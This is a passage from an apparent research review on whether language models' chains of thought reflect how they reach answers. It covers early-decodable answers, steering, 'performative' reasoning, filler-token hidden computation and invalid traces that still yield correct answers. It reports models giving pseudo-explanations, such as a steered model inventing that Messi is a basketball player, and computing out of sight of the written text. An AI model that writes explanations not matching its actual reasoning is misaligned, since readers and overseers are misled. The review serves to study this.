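A probe that predicts the answer early can also save computation. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95%, which cut 68% of the model's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. Goodfire reports a 33% cut in tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

### Answers that a probe can read before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None had been trained with the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models. The tasks were to spot anachronisms and to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no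 better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing a chain of thought | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any of the chain when the chain barely helped, but it did worse when the chain helped more. This pattern did not hold across models on the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain there, at 24 points, yet its answers were also the easiest to predict.

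A probe's success shows only a correlation, so Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answers by steering. At every token after the question, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The comparison used equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$. Strong random pushes changed up to about half the answers, as expected if the model had started choosing at random between two options. Pushing along $w$ changed more answers for every model and task.

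Steering often changed the reasoning too. When the researchers steered a model towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The invented premise shows how a pseudo-explanation can arise when the answer shapes the argument. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. They acknowledge this and say that stopping the steering before the final answer would distinguish these possibilities.

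They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering a different decision, whether a reasoning model calls an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

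### The point where the answer stops changing

Forced answering can also trace how an answer develops. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, apply it after every sentence. This gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change comes at

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

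The answer often changes for a sentence or two and then changes back, so the researchers also smooth the series by ignoring a new answer until it has lasted several sentences. The smoothed results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, are as follows.

| Task | Chains in which the answer never changes | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 |
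| Mathematics with numerical answers | 24% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 |

Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed on only 32% of queries overall, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on about three quarters of the mathematics problems. Answers changed more often on harder tests, including the 2026 AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), but 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

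Many of these questions need no written reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the model could answer them at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, remove such questions. They keep only chains where the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, they place the commitment point at the largest jump:

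$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from having no firm answer to having its final one. Gemma reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before that point, a model sometimes held one or more other answers with fairly high confidence and then rejected them. Chains where this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

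Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in the text, as Zhao and colleagues did for the True Thinking Score. On competition problems, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment point, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison favours their conclusion because the two conditions differ in more than where the errors are. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the commitment point, so no later correct text could offset the errors, whereas when they changed the later numbers, they left the correct derivation in place. Even then, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases, so the later text has some effect on the answer.

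### Comparing each step with the model's internal state

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare at every step whether the model has reached the answer in its activations and in its text. They use the logit lens, which feeds activations from partway through the network into its output stage to see which token they make most likely. If the correct answer gets a probability above 0.3, they count the model as committed and check whether that answer has appeared in the text yet.

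Across nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic puzzles and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, is "confabulated steps", where the text continues but the internal reading barely changes. They interpret these steps as reasoning written after the model has committed to an answer. But a steady reading can be low as well as high, and 85% of these steps occurred without the early lock-in that they detect separately. The 58% is therefore weak evidence about how much text follows a hidden decision.

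The experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing confabulated steps with text from elsewhere lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This result is harder to interpret because steps written after the model commits to an answer come late in the chain, so cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place.

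### How far difficulty explains the differences

The results from Boppana and colleagues and from Cox and colleagues suggest that models decide early when a question is easy for them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* provides similar evidence from altered reasoning steps. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The school mathematics test used altered numbers and the others used altered statements, but matched comparisons showed that the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. Altered numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic, while altered statements misled it in only 6.5% on school mathematics.

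Two results complicate the difficulty account. Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment point depended more on model family than on difficulty. This may be partly because they had already removed the questions that the models could answer without reasoning. Li and colleagues found that text and activations agreed less in settings where the chain of thought improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), which is the opposite of what the difficulty account predicts. However, the relationship was not significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values, and it depended heavily on ProsQA. The evidence favours difficulty as a rough guide to how early a given model decides, but doesn't support using it to compare different models.

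### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than its decision. When a chain of thought discusses several candidate answers, the activations just before each name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer. At points where Qwen3.5-4B, working on artificial logic problems, was about to name a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected from guessing.

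The result reversed when Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to read than the option the model would mention next. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's accuracy was 40 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the researchers could not say which difference caused the reversal. Still, the second experiment makes it unlikely that the early readings on MMLU-Redux only reflected the next word.

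Those readings could still reflect a leaning that later reasoning might overturn. Boppana and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement does in Python 3. It first favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, its reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and its answer changed. On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probes could predict the answers almost perfectly in advance, yet inserting a misleading chain of thought reversed more than half of each model's answers.

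*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from arithmetic. Probes could read information about carried digits inside the chain, but the model's forced answer changed considerably as it wrote and usually became stably correct only near the end. Forced answering is therefore a useful check on a probe, but Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added prompt may push a model into an answer it would later have reconsidered. To reduce this problem, they count an answer as a guess only when confidence is high.

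A probe may also succeed because the answer can be predicted from the question alone. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model that must decide whether to act or abstain, compares its probe with a classifier that sees only the text. The classifier had an AUC of 0.63. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe was statistically no better, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68, and it reached 0.98 only at the end. Without this comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the early scores for signs that the model had already decided. The monitor in *Reasoning Theater* does not provide this comparison, because it could reply "N/A" instead of making its best guess.

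### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

A model that has found its answer may go on to check it, and a check can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing wrong. Measuring the text after the last change of answer cannot show whether such checks are useful, because that text includes only checks that left the answer unchanged. If a check overturns the answer, the last change moves to that point, and the check falls before the measured text.

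Researchers can instead count how often later text corrects an earlier answer across many questions. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first and final answers in reasoning chains from eight models. The text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5%. The models did more of this checking on easier problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking after its first answer, and all five corrections were to formatting.

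Stopping early is another test, because it shows what the model loses without the checks. DeepSeek-R1's 3% loss on MMLU-Redux is small for a 68% reduction in tokens. When Scalena and colleagues stopped chains early on logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and token use fell by only 6%. Some of that loss probably comes from their probe, which sometimes signals a final answer before the model has one. They warn against stopping early in medical, legal or safety-critical work, where even a few wrong answers may be unacceptable.

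## Text that improves the answer without describing how it was reached

If accuracy falls when researchers cut a chain of thought short, the missing text may have mattered for its content, or only for the extra computation it gave the model. Every additional token, even a dot, adds computation.

### Why extra tokens can help whatever they say

A row of dots after a question gives the model extra token positions. Attention can copy parts of the question into these positions, later layers can process those parts, and the position that produces the answer can use the results. The dots themselves hold no information because they are the same for every question.

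Dots let a model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series in which each step depends on the one before. Each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so a result that appears in a late layer at one dot cannot reach the first layer at the next. If the model writes the result down, it becomes part of the input and the next cycle can start from it. Levy and colleagues note that the capacity gained from a token's mere presence is small and does not depend on what the token is.

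### The 2024 experiment with dots

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that rows of dots did not help the large model they tested. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers are unable to use such filler tokens or had not learned to. They trained a 34-million-parameter model from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of multi-digit items and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the items 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and each 10 becomes 0 when the carry is dropped.

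One layer of attention can compare all the pairs in a list, but not all the triples. Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could help. Each dot adds up one pair, the next layer searches for a third item that completes the sum, and the answer position checks whether there was a match at any dot.

On lists of 12 items, the model was right 100% of the time with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. In another test, the researchers took a model trained with dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, so the dot positions held useful results.

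The model learned to use the dots only with special training data. Half of the examples had dots, and the other half spelled out the sums of the pairs, which the model could calculate independently of one another. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the written examples instead had steps that depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

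The benefit of adding dots also has a theoretical limit. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Adding dots keeps the model within this class as long as their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Researchers believe that some problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer can solve those with a long enough chain of thought, because each result it writes adds depth to the computation.

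### Large models that use filler

Some language models released after 2024 benefit from filler without special training, though Pfau and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler after the question. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems without filler and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, dummy Latin text and repeats of the question worked about as well.

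The effect of filler varies by model and task. It gave GPT-4.1 no measurable gain and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic from 53% to 32%. But in Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for hidden computation in two large open models. The table shows the models' accuracy without and with filler.

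| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the mechanism, since those positions cannot attend to the question. Scrambled counting or alphabet sequences helped less than orderly ones, so the content of the filler has some effect.

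One of the equation problems gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Brauer and colleagues could read such values at the filler dots with the logit lens, and earlier steps appeared in earlier layers. Without filler, the values appear in the same order at the answer position, so the dots seem to spread the model's ordinary one-pass calculation over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value instead became readable just before the model wrote it.

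They then tested whether the answer depends on the model's activations at the dots. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death, and copied these activations from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's possible outputs for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it outright. The activations therefore influence the answer but usually do not determine it.

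A row of dots is unlikely to mislead readers because it doesn't look like an explanation. Pfau and colleagues point out that a model could do the same hidden computation while writing fluent sentences about something else, which would give readers a convincing but irrelevant account.

### Training models on the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested this possibility with text that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training text gave a trace, or log, of A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* repeatedly explores the square $n$ with the lowest value of

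$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records each square that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring. The researchers' checker replays the trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

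For a second model, they shuffled the traces among the problems, so each maze came with its correct path but a log of the search through a different maze. They trained a third model on only mazes and paths. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes for which each model found a legal path. All the training mazes were of the first type.

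| Model and training text | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

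In the small model, traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones, although none of the traces it wrote was valid. Consistency seemed to matter more than correctness, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. The experiment does not show that the extra tokens helped at the moment of answering, because the three models were trained differently and the traces may have taught the second model something about mazes in general. The researchers could test this by making that model answer without a trace.

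The table suggests that the content of the trace mattered for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe its results as largely consistent with those from the small model. Swapped traces were no better than no trace, and correct traces raised accuracy on corridor mazes by 21 points.

Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid output either. Among the small model's correct paths on familiar mazes, 97.7% came with a valid trace. In a separate test with less training data, this share fell from 88% on problems of familiar length to 52% on the longest ones, where the model found only 16% of the paths. Across five types of maze, about 8% of the main model's outputs contained a search with no illegal steps, then a path that the search had not found. The trace in these outputs is a pseudo-explanation that a reader could detect only by replaying the search.

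The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), also criticises researchers who treat a longer chain of thought as a sign of more thinking. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the true search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes with randomly scattered walls.

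Results on ordinary questions were mixed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small general models to name the type of question and quote the relevant fact before answering. They trained some models on correct traces and others on traces that gave the wrong type and the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B reached an accuracy of 64% with wrong traces, 53% with correct traces and 60% with none. On real search queries, accuracy was 26% with correct traces and 20% with wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions about overlapping events most accurately with no traces and least accurately with wrong ones, but the difference was only four points.

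One example question is where a man was working while he also worked at a university in the 1960s. A Llama model trained on incorrect reasoning traces wrote that the fact it needed was his job at an air force college in 1959. It then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, which was not in the fact it had quoted.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, 2026) used iGSM, a synthetic version of grade-school mathematics. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the largest possible value is 22. In one problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 of one organ, and each marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many of a second organ as the marsh has manatees. Each manatee therefore has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The marsh has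 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14, so the answer is 14.

The program that generates a problem also records which quantities each step needs. A checker can therefore read the model's trace and test four things:

- The trace defines every name before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities it should.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question.

A model with 124 million parameters was trained only on valid traces of up to 15 operations, then given longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

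| Operations needed | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The 31.6% is a share of the correct answers and equals about 18% of all problems at that length. Of those 750 traces, 352 were too malformed for the checker to read. Another 384 had sound arithmetic and no undefined names, and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. A person who read such a trace without working through the problem would find nothing wrong.

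An invalid trace can still have produced the answer. In the manatee problem, the number of manatees and the number of second organs are both 21. If a step uses the first in place of the second, the checker rejects the step, but the calculation is unchanged and the model may well have relied on that step. Some correct answers are also luck, since a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure whether the traces were faithful. Their figures show that a correct answer is weaker evidence of a valid derivation when the problem is harder than those in training.

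They also repeated the swapping experiment, and the result differed from the mazes. On problems of up to 15 operations, accuracy was 100% with correct traces, 88% with no trace and 82% with swapped traces, so text about the wrong problem was worse than no text. The model with swapped traces solved nearly all the problems that needed four operations or fewer, but only 20% of those that needed 15.

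Milder damage had much less effect. The researchers jumbled all the tokens in the first part of each training trace and left the rest intact. When they jumbled the first 10% of sentences, rounded up, the model did as well as the one with clean traces, even on the longest problems. At 30%, it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. None of these traces passed the checker, but they kept much of their information about the problem, because the jumbled part still contained the right names and numbers and the end was readable.

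### Text as working state

Jumbled text can still help, which fits the "State over Tokens" account that Levy and colleagues propose. They treat the chain of thought as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next cycle needs to continue. Unlike a log, a state does not have to describe what the program has done. For example, a version of their Catalan program could work out two numbers in each cycle, write down only the second, and still reach the right answer.

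Training for correct answers does not require that people can understand this state. But this account does not cover dots and swapped traces, which carry no results from one cycle to the next. Where they help, they must do so in another way, such as by providing room for parallel work. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call speculative: whether or not a person can interpret the text, it may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, perhaps by making the problem resemble the training data.

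### Separating the text's presence from its meaning

The small-model experiments prove that a transformer can write irrelevant text and still answer correctly, but they cannot show how often large general models do this. A model trained on swapped traces has to treat the text as unrelated to the problem, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way can use what it writes. The small models had also never been trained on ordinary language, and when Valmeekam and colleagues used a model that had, the benefit of swapped traces disappeared. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their models to the most advanced systems. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics of AI reasoning, also accepted that negative findings from smaller models may not always hold for the latest ones.

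Filler gives a more direct estimate for a large model. Let $A$ be accuracy with no text, with filler or with a chain of thought. The total gain from the chain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{chain}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{chain}} - A_{\text{filler}})$$

The benefit of a reasoning chain can be divided into the effect of having extra tokens and the effect of what they contain. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with no text, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Of the 45.4 points gained, 5.8 came from filler and 39.6 from content. The chain could be much longer than the filler, but length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because counting to 3,000 instead of 300 gave no further improvement. For this model on these problems, most of the benefit depended on which tokens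 it wrote. These scores don't show whether it used the tokens in their ordinary sense, but paraphrasing the chain could help to settle that.

Showing that text has "no causal link" to an answer therefore requires comparing it with other text as well as with no text. If unrelated text of the same length and form works equally well, the content made no difference, even if deleting the text would lower accuracy. Removing one sentence at a time showed that almost no single sentence was necessary for Kimi-K2.5's answers, but this test cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of having text at all, because nearly all the text stays in place.

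## Long openings and padding in mathematical solutions

Language models' solutions to mathematics problems often contain much more text than the argument needs. In an invented example, a bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 44 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does it fill? The table goes through a solution, also invented, sentence by sentence.

| | Sentence | Role | Effect of removing it from the argument |
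|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We are told that a bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 44 and packs the rest in bags of 4. | Restatement | None, because the question contains all of it |
| 2 | We will find the total, subtract the rolls sold and divide by the bag size. | Announced plan | None, because sentences 4 to 6 carry it out |
| 3 | Recall that division splits a quantity into equal groups. | Definition | None |
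| 4 | The bakery bakes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | Calculation | Sentence 5 has no source for the 72 |
| 5 | It has 72 − 44 = 28 rolls left. | Calculation | Sentence 6 has no source for the 28 |
| 6 | These fill 28 ÷ 4 = 7 bags. | Calculation | The argument never reaches the answer |
| 7 | Check: 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 44 = 72. | Check | None, because there is no mistake to find |
| 8 | To confirm, 72 − 44 = 28 and 28 ÷ 4 = 7. | Repeated check | None, because it copies sentences 5 and 6 |

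The argument needs only sentences 4, 5 and 6. Sentences 7 and 8 are checks. Sentence 7 works backwards from the answer, so it could reveal a mistake in the subtraction or division. Sentence 8 repeats the original subtraction and division, so it would probably repeat any mistake in them.

The sentences the model needed to reach the answer may differ from those the argument needs. On a problem this easy, the model may have reached 7 before it wrote anything, in which case even the written calculations had no effect on the answer. Or the restatement may have helped it pick out the numbers, and the plan may have determined which calculations it wrote next. Process noise is the part of a written solution that gives a reader no information about how the model produced the solution. Sentences that can be removed without breaking the argument may be process noise, but confirming this requires testing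 the model.

### Repeated problem statements in real solutions

*SLAT* (Yao, Luo et al., 2026) includes several real solutions with this kind of padding. A reasoning model correctly answered which number is a multiple of every integer, but repeated the phrase "multiple of every integer" in one sentence after another. On a problem about dividing 3 men and 4 women into three groups, much of its text restated the conditions almost word for word. On a problem that came down to 0.25 × 22,000 = 5,500, it added a check in imitation Python code that defined the constants, converted the units and printed the result.

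In such passages, the model gave nearly every token a very high probability. The researchers use this to find padding automatically. They slide a window of seven tokens along the solution and count the windows whose joint probability is at least 0.9. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model gave to token $j$, the count is

$$C = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_t \, p_{t+1} \cdots p_{t+6} \ge 0.9\,\right]$$

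A window passes only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.985 or more. A predictable stretch of 20 tokens contains 14 windows, so longer stretches count for more. During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for each correct answer, minus a small penalty proportional to $C$. This penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping a wrong answer short.

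After this training, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 4,176 tokens instead of 8,404, and its accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 66.0% to 66.4%. But only the trained model had extra practice on mathematics, which may have hidden a loss from the trimming. A comparison on Qwen3-14B avoids this problem, because both versions had reinforcement learning and only one had the penalty. The penalty reduced average length from 5,024 to 2,677 tokens and accuracy from 60.9% to 60.6%, with larger losses of about 1.5 points on each of the two hardest sets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 48.8% to between 43.8% and 46.9%, depending on the settings.

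Predictable text can still be useful. After "72 − 44 =", the token 28 is nearly certain, yet the next line of the bakery solution needs it. Yao and colleagues support their rule with a theorem about when a passage costs more in length than it could gain in accuracy. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes the passage, $P$ its overall chance of a correct answer, $\lambda$ the price of one token, and $\Delta L$ the extra length of solutions that contain the passage. Their condition then simplifies to

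$$\Delta L > \frac{P}{\lambda \pi}$$

Raising $\pi$ from 0.5 to 1 only halves the length required. If $P$ is 0.6 and the penalty per token is 0.001, even a passage that the model is almost certain to write must add more than 600 tokens before the theorem applies. The theorem is therefore little reason to treat predictability itself as a sign of waste. The Qwen3-14B result is better evidence of waste because it shows that a model can learn to manage with about half the text, although the original model may still have used the other half.

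### Whether repeating the question helps

In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether restating the question at the start of a solution, which they call an echo, has a function. Three open reasoning models wrote echoes in 71–86% of their solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A small classifier detected the echoes from the question and the first 32 words of each solution, with 91% accuracy on held-out examples.

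Their first measure compares how predictable a solution is with and without its echo. For a question $x$ and a text $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, they take the average log-probability per token and subtract:

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(y_{\text{full}}) - \mathcal{L}(y_{\text{trimmed}})$$

A positive gap means that the full text is more natural to the model. This is expected because an echo copies words from the question and a trimmed solution begins abruptly. The researchers claim that the gap is larger when the answer is right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, the mean gap was 2.523 over 819 correct solutions and 2.442 over 500 wrong ones.

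The difference of 0.081 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.77 within each group. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct solution has a larger gap than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 53% of the time. This isn't a strong correlation, although Hao and colleagues call it one. It is statistically significant in a regression that also includes the length of the echo.

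The figures also conflict with the definition, under which the gap should be zero for a solution with no echo. The classifier found no echo in 334 of the 1,319 solutions, and with that many zeros, the standard deviation would have to be at least 1.3. The researchers therefore probably cut opening text from those solutions too. They removed about 219 tokens on average, which is long for a restated school problem, and the removed text may include some of the reasoning.

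A second version of the measure covers only the text after the echo and compares how predictable that text is with and without the echo. The difference was larger for wrong solutions (1.294) than for correct ones (1.145). An echo makes the continuation more predictable to the model whether or not the continuation is right.

Hao and colleagues then measured attention between tokens. In the middle layers, the tokens of correct solutions gave 14.5% of their attention to the opening, compared with 11.6% in wrong solutions. Attention to the original question differed by less than one percentage point. In one correct solution, the attention fell mainly on the quantities in the echo, such as "16" and "eggs". These results fit the idea that the model uses its own restatement, but the same pattern could appear if correct solutions were shorter, because the opening would then make up more of the available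 text. The robustness checks vary the length of the opening but not the length of the solution.

To test for a causal effect, they took wrong solutions that had no echo, cut each one in half and let the model continue, either directly or after they inserted the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Correct after continuing directly | Correct after the inserted phrase |
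|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, with no reasoning training | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The gains of 10.4 and 7.9 points are substantial, but the inserted phrase contains nothing from the question. It prompts the model to look again, halfway through a solution that is already going wrong. A phrase such as "let me check my work" might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment also cannot show what a restatement does at the start of a solution that is going well.

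A training experiment in the same paper tests the effect of the echo more directly. The researchers made two versions of the same set of correct solutions, one with an opening echo and one without, and fine-tuned models on each. Qwen3-8B-Base then solved 94.2% of GSM8K problems when trained with echoes and 90.8% when trained without them. On MathQA, a different set of problems, it solved 58.8% and 47.0%. The DeepSeek model showed no such advantage on GSM8K. It scored 78.2% with echoes and 80.5% without under strict marking, and the two scores were almost equal under lenient marking. The solutions with echoes were also longer, at 175 tokens against 136, and there was no control version with 39 tokens of other text. The opening therefore probably helps some models, but the experiment doesn't show that its content is the reason.

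### Repeating the question in the prompt

A second copy of a question might help because a model processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a list of options comes before the question itself, the model processes the options without any information from the question. In a second copy, every token can draw on the whole of the first.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of sending the whole prompt twice. They ran the tests in early 2025 on seven widely used models, which they told to answer without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The largest gains came on artificial tasks that depend on looking something up. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from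 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the repeated content mattered.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, the benefit of repeating the prompt almost vanished, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. They attribute this to the models already repeating parts of the question when they reason. If so, a second copy of the prompt can replace that repetition. But the ties could also occur because a model that writes out its intermediate results depends less on its first reading of the question, whether or not it restates anything. Later models may also gain from repetition for a different reason. In Greenblatt's tests on Claude Opus 4.5, counting to 300 worked about as well as repeating the problem.

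### Separating length from content

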